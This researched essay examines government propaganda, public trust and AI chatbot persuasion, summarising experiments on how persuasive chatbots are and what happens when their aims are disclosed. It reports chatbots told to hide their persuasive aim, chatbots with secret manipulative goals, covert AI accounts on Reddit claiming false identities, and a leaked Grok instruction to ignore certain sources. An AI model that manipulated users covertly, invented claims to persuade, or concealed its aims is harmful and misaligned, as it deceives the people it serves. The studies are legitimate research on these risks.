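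The researchers did not measure trust, so the stronger sense of belonging among supporters only hints that the videos raised their trust. The slideshows may also have cheered people up, which would make the videos seem to cause more anger and anxiety than they did. In both surveys, at least half of the opponents who saw a government video thought the government was running the survey, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who saw the slideshow. Some may therefore have hidden their willingness to protest. A list experiment found no sign of this, but the researchers included it only in the 2023 survey, after the deterrent effect had faded. As in China, participants answered straight after a single viewing, and years of such videos could have a larger effect or just bore people.

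### Which governments have most to lose

Propaganda's effect on trust depends partly on how many citizens already support the government. Suppose a campaign raises trust by 5 points among supporters and lowers it by 10 among everybody else. If 70% of citizens support the government, average trust rises by half a point. If only half do, it falls by 2.5 points. A campaign that raises average trust in a popular government can therefore lower it once the government loses support, which is when the government is most tempted to use propaganda.

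Autocrats can also change who is in the audience. In research on Russia, Lamberova and Sonin (2023) find that repression and propaganda reinforce each other, because a regime that represses its most sceptical citizens can direct more propaganda at the rest. Trust may then look high in surveys partly because the regime has jailed or frightened the sceptics.

A government that rules mainly by fear can survive without being believed, as long as its power holds. Losing trust is more dangerous for the rulers Guriev and Treisman call informational autocrats, who want to be popular rather than feared and depend on convincing citizens that they are competent. They usually leave some independent media open, where citizens can learn the truth. Shirikov's surveys suggest that loyal supporters will not look for it, but an informational autocrat who loses their loyalty has little else to rely on.

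Elected governments are probably even more vulnerable, though most of this evidence comes from Russia, China and Turkey. They cannot silence sceptics, and a free press and an opposition that could win have strong reasons to expose a lie early. Early exposure may limit the damage, and voters can remove the politician responsible without giving up on the state. But a health ministry needs people who voted against the government to accept its vaccines, and messages that please the government's supporters will not persuade them.

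## What AI changes in state persuasion

Propaganda that pleases a government's supporters is little help when the government needs everyone else to cooperate. Chatbots may be better at persuading those other people. In recent experiments, they had a larger effect on people who initially disagreed than on people who already agreed. A chatbot can also argue with each citizen in private.

### A poster and a chatbot

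| | Poster or broadcast | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Expensive to make, then almost free for each extra viewer | Some cost to set up, then a few pence of computing for each conversation |
| Reach | Everybody who walks past or tunes in | Only people who open it and keep talking |
| Conversation | Cannot answer an objection | Answers each person's objections |
| Visibility to outsiders | Journalists and opponents see what the public sees | Outsiders see only their own conversations |
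| Records | Copies survive, but not what people thought of them | A transcript of every conversation, if the operator keeps it |

Governments have always been able to talk to citizens one at a time, but only if they could find enough people to do it. Creel's committee needed 75,000 volunteers to give short speeches in cinemas. Professionals are expensive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid canvassers £140 an hour to compete with chatbots in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23. Each of Creel's volunteers also knew what the committee wanted him to say and could have told a reporter. A handful of staff can write a chatbot's instructions, so far fewer people could reveal them.

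Chatbots are weak at reaching people because people have to choose to talk to them, whereas people saw wartime posters whether they wanted to or not. The researchers who measured chatbots' influence paid participants to talk to them. Public-service chatbots may avoid this problem, since people already come to them with questions.

An auditor with a chatbot's transcripts could count how many citizens had received a false claim, whereas no historian can recover what a Four Minute Man said to a heckler. But the government or its supplier holds the transcripts, and could delete them or refuse to release them on privacy grounds.

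### How far a chatbot can move opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of what makes a chatbot persuasive. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The study covered 707 issues and 42,357 people, or 76,977 participants when those who took part more than once are counted each time. The persuasive effect is the gap between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

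Conversation itself made a difference. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5, a model from the company OpenAI, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved it by 10.5. Hackenburg and colleagues then tested several ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Training the model to persuade | Up to 51% more |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 27% more than just telling it to be persuasive (10.6 points against 8.3) |
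| Using ten times as much computing power to build it | About 1.6 points more |
| Giving it information about the user | About 0.4 points more, and never more than 1 |

The most effective training method used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this raised one small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Some models of this size run on a laptop, so a government would not need a large AI company's help.

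The study's result for personalisation goes against a common fear that AI will find the arguments each voter is most susceptible to. The models had a person's opinion, the reasons for it and at most nine other facts, such as age and party. A state also has tax and medical records, and the experiments cannot show how much more persuasive those would make a model.

In a second set of experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises the main results. Two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the two previous elections. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5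 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have shifted less because they already knew a great deal about both candidates, which would fit Little's argument about familiar subjects.

Advertisements and chatbots are hard to compare across separate studies, so *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested both on the same issue. After a conversation with a chatbot, the share of Americans who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants was about 20 percentage points higher than in a comparison group. A video of 30 to 60 seconds with a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. The chatbots never refused the task, so their makers' safeguards did not prevent it. But instructing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to use facts and evidence made it less persuasive,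 so a ministry could not count on the same instructions working with every model.

Chatbots also persuaded people more than elite debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues matched them against 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The chatbots moved opinion 4.6 points further. Their advantage came mostly from volume. They sent nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the chatbots to short messages at human speed, the advantage disappeared.

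A government often cares more about what citizens do than what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the chatbots increased signing mainly by prompting existing supporters. A vaccination campaign might therefore need different approaches for people who forget to get vaccinated and people who doubt the vaccine, though signing a petition is a much smaller step than having an injection.

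### The price in accuracy

Training and instructions that made the models in the *Science* study more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 19% of them inaccurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence raised its share of inaccurate claims from 22% to 38%.

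They also estimated what would happen if somebody used every method at once:

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among people who had disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one false claim in an average conversation and nearly seven in the most persuasive ones.

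The falsehoods do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and a model that has to keep producing them may run out of true ones. If a ministry checked every claim before its chatbot used it, the chatbot would have fewer claims to make and would probably persuade fewer people.

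This changes how a state might come to deceive its citizens. Japan's press officers knew that they were hiding the loss of aircraft carriers. A ministry that asks for the most persuasive chatbot it can get may spread thousands of falsehoods that no official chose or even read. Under O'Neill's distinction between error and deceit, these would be errors until the ministry learned of the problem and carried on. Citizens who caught the chatbot in a falsehood would have trouble telling whether it was an error or deceit.

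Errors may also be more common in some governments' messages than in others'. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stay factual, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai suggest in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that gaps in the models' knowledge can cause this imbalance even when nobody intends it.

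### How long the effect lasts

Much of the effect fades. About a third of it remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' study, according to Vargiu and Nai, and 36% to 42% in the *Science* study. The longest follow-up comes from the contest with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 people, most of whom had talked to a chatbot or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. The chatbots' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an experiment on charitable giving, chatbots raised far more money than professional fundraisers on the day, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

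All of these people had agreed to take part in paid online studies, so the results are weak evidence of how a persuasive chatbot would affect a citizen who meets it while renewing a driving licence. That citizen might pay less attention and forget sooner, but might also meet the same chatbot every few months, and the repetition could sustain the effect.

Because the effect fades, persuasion is less worthwhile for a government. It would have to keep persuading people to hold opinion in place, and it could be caught in each new conversation. The distrust that follows a discovery can last much longer than ten months, as it did in Peru. No experiment has yet compared the lasting effects on opinion and trust by persuading people with a chatbot, revealing the persuasion to some of them, and measuring both a year later.

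### Whose chatbot it is

In the studies of Argentine inflation and Japanese war news, people who distrusted a source gave less weight to what it told them. Distrust might protect citizens from a government's chatbot in the same way. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested a related idea on 403 American adults. Half read that they would be talking to "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and half to "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, which argued against the person's view on either government surveillance or social media.

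Before the conversation, people thought the Chinese model was equally competent but less likely to be honest and to care about its users. Afterwards, they had moved towards its position about as far as people who thought they had talked to an American model. Across all participants, average agreement with the chatbot rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale where 100 was full agreement. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who could not recall the label, so forgetting it cannot explain the result.

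The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so part of the 10-point rise could have come from asking people the same question twice. That does not affect the comparison between the two labels. A more serious limit is that the label named a company's home country, not a government. A Chinese firm has no obvious motive to mislead people about whether social media makes them stupid, but a finance ministry clearly has one when its chatbot argues for a tax. If the result did carry over to governments, citizens could distrust a state adviser and still end up agreeing with it.

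### The arithmetic of discovery

Every message that misleads people carries some risk of exposure. Suppose each message has a 0.1% chance of being exposed, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is exposed is then about 10% for 100 messages (1 − 0.999^100), 63% for 1,000, and more than 99.9% for 10,000. Because AI makes messages so cheap to produce, this calculation suggests that a government using it to mislead people would almost certainly be caught.

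A false claim is much less likely to be exposed in a private conversation than on a poster. Thousands of people see a poster, some of them know the subject, and anybody can compare it with last month's. Usually only one person sees a conversation, and that person is a poor judge of its honesty. In the contest study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If each conversation had a one-in-a-million chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure would be 0.1% after 1,000 conversations and 63% after a million.

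The conversations are not independent either, because the same instruction lies behind all of them. In the extreme case, 1,000 conversations depend on one secret that has a 0.1% chance of getting out. The chance of discovery is then 0.1%, instead of the 63% it would be if each conversation carried that risk independently, but a discovery exposes all 1,000 at once. On average, one conversation comes to light in either case. A minister who expects to leave in two years may find the shared secret an attractive gamble, while the state has to face the consequences for decades.

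An instruction shared across a chatbot's conversations can leak in ways that a poster campaign cannot. In February 2025 users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to show its instructions, and found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company withdrew the line and blamed an employee. Researchers can also put the same question to a chatbot from hundreds of accounts and compare the answers, though this is harder if citizens have to log in under their own names. A model that learned to slant its answers in training may have no written instruction to find, so the evidence would lie in its training data and in the memories of the people who chose that data.

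When an instruction to mislead people becomes public, it should reduce trust more than a false statement would. In the reputation model, belief that the government was candid was still 31% after one false reassurance, because honest governments also make mistakes. An instruction to mislead people is hard to write by mistake. If a strategic government were 100 times as likely as a candid one to have written it, that belief would fall from 80% to about 4%.

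### Governments that already use AI-made material

Several governments have shown their own citizens AI-made pictures, video or text, some openly and some not. In 2018 China's state news agency, Xinhua, introduced a newsreader that it advertised as AI. In early 2023 Venezuelan state television showed reports from House of News, which looked like an English-language channel and covered the country's economy favourably. Its presenters were computer-generated figures from a commercial video service, and journalists recognised them because the company offered the same faces to other customers. It remained unclear who had ordered the videos.

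The White House has used AI images and made little attempt to hide it. In March 2025 its X account posted a cartoon, in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli, of a real woman weeping as an immigration officer handcuffed her. In January 2026 the account posted an image that looked like a photograph, showing the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears after her arrest over a protest at a Minnesota church. The homeland security secretary had already posted the original, in which she was calm, and reporters compared the two. A White House official responded to the criticism by saying that the memes would continue.

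The altered photograph fits the definition of propaganda, since it invented a fact to serve the sender's purpose. Discovering the alteration took hours and required only a second copy of the picture, not a leak. The official's reply also suggests that the White House expected little harm from being caught, at least among its supporters. That expectation may be right, since the Russians Shirikov studied went on trusting a channel they knew was biased, and trust in the US government already divides sharply by party.

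AI-written text is harder to spot, and careless mistakes reveal it more often than investigation does. In May 2025 a White House commission published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that it cited nonexistent studies, and other reporters found a marker left by OpenAI's software in its references. The White House blamed formatting errors and issued a corrected version. The false references may well have been an accident, but they appeared in a document meant to change parents' minds about their children's food and medicines.

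None of these cases shows what happened to trust. People learned of each case amid much other political news, and nobody compared trust among those who heard about it with trust among similar people who did not.

### The liar's dividend

AI fakes can also help a government that has never made one. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, liars can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend."

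AI can help a state deny real evidence by making convincing fakes more common. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that soldiers killed civilians in a village, and then a video of the killing appears. If the killing happened, there was a 50% chance that somebody would film it. If it did not happen, there was a 1% chance that somebody would produce a convincing fake. Seeing the video should raise belief in the killing from 20% to about 93%. If AI raises the chance of a convincing fake to 20%, the same genuine video should raise belief to only about 38%. The army can then deny the killing more credibly, without having faked anything itself.

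Video of wrongdoing weakened false denials in the experiments that Williamson summarises, but people may not accept video as proof for much longer. More videos of the same kind would not help much, because someone who can fake one can fake many. A different kind of evidence, such as satellite pictures of new graves or a hospital's records, would help more. Similarly, several price indices built from separate data made Argentina's false inflation figures hard to defend.

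Something close to the village example happened in Iran after American strikes hit an elementary school in the city of Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad at once called it AI-generated, which left mourners having to prove that their children were dead. Later checks confirmed that the photograph was real. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, point out that the Iranian state had itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication.

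The accounts that rejected the photograph had political reasons to do so, and might have rejected it without AI. A better sign of the state's lost credibility is how some Iranians had reacted when Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025. Alimardani and Rigot write that these Iranians did not believe the strikes were killing civilians, and assumed that their government was exaggerating or inventing the toll. Alimardani and Rigot attribute this to decades of official lies, though they give no figures for how many people doubted the reports. The pattern resembles that of the Americans and Britons who remembered false atrocity stories from one war and doubted true ones in the next.

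It can harm ordinary people too. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, went online to raise money to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English words embroidered on his blanket were garbled. Misspelled English is common on cheap textiles, but the accusers had learned that AI systems make mistakes with lettering, and he spent hours arguing that he was real.

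An honest warning can fail for the same reason. During the strikes on Iran in June 2025, AI-made emergency alerts and imitations of official messages circulated alongside the real ones while internet and telephone connections were failing. Iranians deciding whether to leave home had to judge whether an alert came from the authorities and, if so, whether the authorities were telling the truth.

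## What people do when a chatbot's purpose is revealed

A chatbot can change people's minds without their knowing that it was meant to. They may learn its purpose at the start, because the government tells them, or months later from a newspaper. In either case they may discount what the chatbot said, think less of the government, or not care. Several experiments published in 2026 measured these reactions, but none used a government's chatbot.

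Most of the researchers started from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 1994. In this model, people pick up ideas over the years about how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them, they use those ideas to ask what the persuader wants, look for flaws in the argument and give the message less weight. For example, a customer may discount a shop assistant's compliment on a coat after remembering that the assistant earns a commission.

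On this model, a notice reduces persuasion only if people learn something new from it about the persuader's intent. Labelling a chatbot as a machine should therefore have little effect on people who already know it is one, but disclosing the persuader's intent should make them more sceptical.

### An identity label against an intent disclosure

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two notices in an experiment with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, exchanged two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot's instructions, taken from the 2025 *Science* study of persuasive chatbots, were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

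One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, which explained that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the chat. The last group's card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, showed the text of its instructions, and disclosed that it had been told not to reveal its aim. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen.

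| | No notice | Identity label | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Anger (1 to 7) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| The campaign's methods are acceptable (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Support for penalising the campaign (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

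The lower four rows are estimates for a participant who began neutral about the policy.

The identity label had no detectable effect on persuasion, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it. But at least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no notice, knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the group with no notice wrongly remembered seeing a label.

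The intent disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, with an estimated reduction on all 60 issues. Of the people who saw it, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot in their messages, compared with about 7% in the other groups. About a fifth of those who saw the disclosure could not recall it afterwards, so its effect on people who took it in was probably larger, at an estimated 8.6 points.

Even fully informed participants moved 6.3 points. They weren't necessarily gullible, because people who know that a campaign has picked its facts can still learn something from those facts, as the judge does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example.

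The last row of the table is the experiment's closest measure of lost trust. It averages answers about whether an organisation using this approach is untrustworthy, should lose support, should have to answer for it publicly, and harms its own cause. The intent disclosure raised the average by about a third of a point, an increase that chance would rarely produce. But the average stayed below the middle of the scale, hardly anyone was angry, and people who had read the chatbot's instructions still found the campaign's methods slightly more acceptable than not.

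Participants may have disapproved partly because of the secrecy. The card revealed both that the chatbot would try to persuade them and that it had orders to hide this, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot separate the effects of the two. A ministry that announced its aim and gave no order to conceal it might lose less trust than this campaign did. But it might also lose its audience, because participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, while citizens could close the window when they saw the notice.

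### Warnings that do not depend on the sponsor

A government that wants to hide its purpose will not disclose it, but somebody else could warn its citizens. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. It told participants that language models can sound confident, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Across both experiments, this warning and a more specific version reduced attitude change by 48%.

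In the second experiment, the more specific warning also told participants which side the chatbot would take. It reduced attitude change by 3.5 points, and the general warning reduced it by 3.2. Both estimates are imprecise, so one could be noticeably better than the other. Still, the result suggests that a school or a newspaper could use the general warning to give people much of the protection of an intent disclosure without knowing any particular chatbot's instructions. But the warning might also make people resist a chatbot that is right, for example about a vaccine. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to later research.

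A warning can also appear during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a secret, harmful aim. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to say that the chatbot could be manipulative. DISARM then labelled each manipulative reply with the kind of pressure the reply applied, and users could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it.

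Participants with the ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, and those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The reduction was larger than in the other experiments, perhaps because DISARM displayed the tactic the chatbot had chosen before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them hardly more often than chance. A tool like DISARM therefore works best when whoever runs the chatbot cooperates, which a government trying to hide its aim would not do.

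Few people challenged the chatbot's motives, even with these warnings on the screen. Smith and colleagues classified 1,927 messages from DISARM users. About 28% disputed the content of the advice, under 5% confronted the chatbot about manipulation, and 40% offered no resistance.

Disclosure does not always reduce persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books had secretly been marked as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote those books, 61% of people chose one. When participants also received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, 56% did, a difference that could be due to chance. Disclosure may have had little effect because the stakes were low. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average no worse than the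 others, and readers who like the sound of a book may not care who is promoting it. Citizens might be just as unconcerned about a chatbot that encourages them to renew a passport early, but much more concerned about one that defends a tax.

### Whether users notice by themselves

Users rarely detect a chatbot's purpose when nobody discloses it. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, only 22% of people whose chatbot openly pushed the sponsored books reported any bias, and 15% did when the chatbot was instructed to be subtle. The subtle chatbot persuaded fewer people, but 41% still chose a sponsored book, twice the share expected by chance.

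In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated use teaches people which chatbots to doubt. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. In one experiment with university students, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations for some students, and for the wrong answer in all four for others. In the fifth, it always tried to talk the student out of a correct answer, usually one the student was very sure of.

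| Share of students who gave up their correct answer | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who could check a chatbot's record learned to discount one that had often been wrong. Students without that information found a chatbot that had been wrong four times out of four about as persuasive as one that had always been right; the difference in the bottom row could be chance. Argentine households could tell that official inflation figures were misleading because they went shopping every week. Somebody who asks a ministry's chatbot how a pension reform will affect the economy gets no such feedback, or gets it ten years later.

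In another of the experiments, even students who knew that the chatbot was often wrong could not tell why. They rated "made errors" and "intentionally instructed to argue for an incorrect answer" as almost equally likely explanations, although the second was true. In the reputation model, a government loses less trust over a falsehood when honest errors are common. Chatbots are known for making things up, so a ministry that had ordered a falsehood could blame the software, and many people would find that plausible unless the instruction leaked.

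The students were answering quiz questions with no money at stake, and all five conversations took place in one sitting. Citizens who depend on a benefit might check more carefully. But a real case of covert persuasion also lasted for months on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum that invites people to argue with one another's opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) recounts that researchers at the University of Zurich, a public university, ran AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, and in 43% of them they claimed an identity or experience to win credibility. Moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended.

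### Learning the purpose afterwards

When the Reddit moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, users objected fiercely to the hidden automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The case shows that people can resent covert persuasion by AI when they discover it, even from an institution with no obvious wish to exploit them. It doesn't show how common the resentment was, because the loudest users may not have been typical. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the AI accounts' comments, not the public's trust in universities. A ministry's chatbot would also speak under the ministry's own name, without the false identities that caused much of the anger.

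Laboratory participants reacted more calmly. Before the chat, Smith and colleagues asked them to rate their trust in AI assistants in general from 1 to 7. At the end of the experiment, the researchers told everybody that the chatbot had manipulated them and what it had been trying to achieve, then asked for the rating again.

| Belief about AI assistants in general | Ordinary window: before and after | DISARM: before and after |
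|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.3 → 5.0 | 5.2 → 4.8 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.6 → 4.5 (could be chance) | 4.6 → 4.2 |
| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.0 → 4.5 | 4.8 → 4.3 |
| I would act on their advice without checking it | 3.3 → 3.0 | 3.5 → 3.1 |

The fall in both groups looks like spillover from one chatbot's manipulation to trust in other AI systems. Smith and colleagues attribute it to exposure to a manipulative chatbot. But they had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, and they asked the questions only before the chat and after the explanation, so they cannot tell how much of the fall came from the conversation and how much from learning the chatbot's purpose. Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered trust in generative AI by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance. The honesty rating in Smith and colleagues'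 study fell by the equivalent of 8 or 9 points on that scale. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but hearing that a chatbot might manipulate people seems to lower trust much less than hearing that one has just done so.

People who learned the chatbot's purpose only at the end lowered their rating of its advice's accuracy from 4.9 to 3.9, while those who had seen DISARM's warnings during the chat ended at 3.2. The chatbot evidently kept some of its influence even after people learned its purpose. Something similar happened with the e-books. Salvi and colleagues let people swap their book for a dollar, then told them which books the chatbot had been promoting and offered the swap again. The share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, and most of those who had kept it the first time kept it again.

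Discovery can also more than reverse the persuasion if a correction comes with it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100, and participants' trust in AI also rose. The researchers then told participants about the deception, and a second chatbot rebutted each false claim. Belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. Participants believed the second chatbot even though the first had lied to them, perhaps because the researchers had vouched for it. An honest correction can undo a false belief, but until somebody makes it, a government's deception may increase trust in the government.

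People can also think less of a chatbot without becoming harder to persuade. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants learned halfway through each session that the chatbot had been secretly adapting to their physiological signals. They then rated it as less persuasive, but their attitudes kept shifting much as before. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings.

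### From an unnamed campaign to a government

The third step of the pessimistic argument is that citizens would discover and resent state persuasion by AI at least as often as they did the older kind. The experiments point against the claim about discovery, because users seldom notice a hidden purpose. Discovery would therefore depend on leaks, auditors and journalists. The evidence on resentment is mixed, and none of it compares AI with a poster, a leaflet or a human official.

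The sponsor in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was an unnamed campaign, and people expect campaigns to take sides. They might resent persuasion more from a tax office, which they expect to simply answer their question, or they might forgive it if they support the government or think the cause is good. These experiments also took place within a single session, so they can't show whether mild disapproval fades within days or hardens as the story stays in the news. In Peru, people were still avoiding public clinics 17 years after the sterilisation programme came to light.

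People who are told a chatbot's purpose before they use it can allow for the bias, and the notice is some evidence that the sponsor is candid. People who find out a month later learn that the sponsor hid its purpose while they relied on its advice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results may therefore understate what a government would lose by being caught.

A better experiment would name a real public body and follow people for at least a year. Researchers would assign citizens at random to one of these groups:

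| What people use | What they learn about its purpose |
|---|---|
| A neutral AI adviser | Nothing |
| An AI adviser with instructions to defend a policy | Nothing until the study ends |
| The same persuasive adviser | An intent disclosure at the start |
| The same persuasive adviser | A news report reveals the instructions a month later |
| A leaflet from the same body, written to persuade but presented as neutral information | A news report reveals its purpose a month later |
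| A neutral AI adviser | The same news report, about other people's conversations |

Comparing the fourth group with the first would show how much trust the government loses when a campaign is discovered, and comparing it with the third would show how much of that loss the government could have avoided by being open. The leaflet group would show whether people resent AI more than older methods. The last group matters because most citizens would hear of a scandal without having used the chatbot. Some participants in each group should instead deal with a campaign whose sponsor is unnamed, to measure the effect of the government's name.

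A week, six months and a year after the news report, researchers would need to ask people whether they trust the responsible body and an unrelated one, such as a vaccination service, and record whether they still use both. If 40% of people trusted the vaccination service to begin with, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35%, and about 9,300 for a fall to 38%, compared with the 500 or so that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had.

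The Zurich case shows the ethical difficulty, since a public body that deceived citizens for research could cause the damage it wanted to measure. Participants would have to agree in advance to having some information withheld, and the chatbot should make only true claims. Advance consent would probably lower the estimated loss of trust, because people who volunteer for a study expect surprises.

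The experiment would also guarantee discovery, so it could not show how often discovery happens. To measure that, researchers could give journalists and auditors a few dozen chatbots, some of them built to persuade, and record how many of those they identified and how long it took. The persuasive chatbots should include some slanted by hidden instructions and some by training alone.

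## Government AI advisers and messaging systems

Governments have not waited for such an experiment before giving their citizens AI advisers.

### What public bodies run now

In May 2026 the British government launched GOV.UK Chat in the app for its main website, GOV.UK. People who opt in can type a question and get a short answer, with links to the official pages it is based on. The chatbot had been in the app for seven weeks without publicity, and more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Tax, driving and benefits were the most popular subjects. The app had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so fewer than one in fifty had tried the chatbot.

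In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the Government Digital Service describes how the chatbot produces an answer. A language model first separates questions that official guidance can answer from greetings and requests for advice. The system then searches the guidance for passages close in meaning to the question, giving some types of document more weight. The model, one of the Claude models made by the American company Anthropic, writes an answer from those passages alone. Finally, the model checks the draft for forbidden content, which includes personal information, advice on anything illegal and "political rhetoric", according to the service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. The Government Digital Service says that the chatbot does not give advice, but it is an AI adviser in the sense used here.

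New York City launched an AI adviser in autumn 2023 to explain regulations to business owners, and took it down in February 2026. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that it gave answers that would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips, and told shops they could refuse cash, which city law forbids. It also could not correctly state the minimum wage.

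Ukraine's Diia.AI carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Since May 2026 people have been able to get a residency certificate by asking for one in the government's mobile app, and the assistant tells drivers about new traffic fines and sends a payment link (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). More than 200,000 people had used an earlier version on the government's website by March (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, 2026). Unlike GOV.UK Chat, which only responds to questions, Diia.AI can start a conversation. This is convenient for paying a fine, but the same feature would let a government send people arguments they hadn't asked for.

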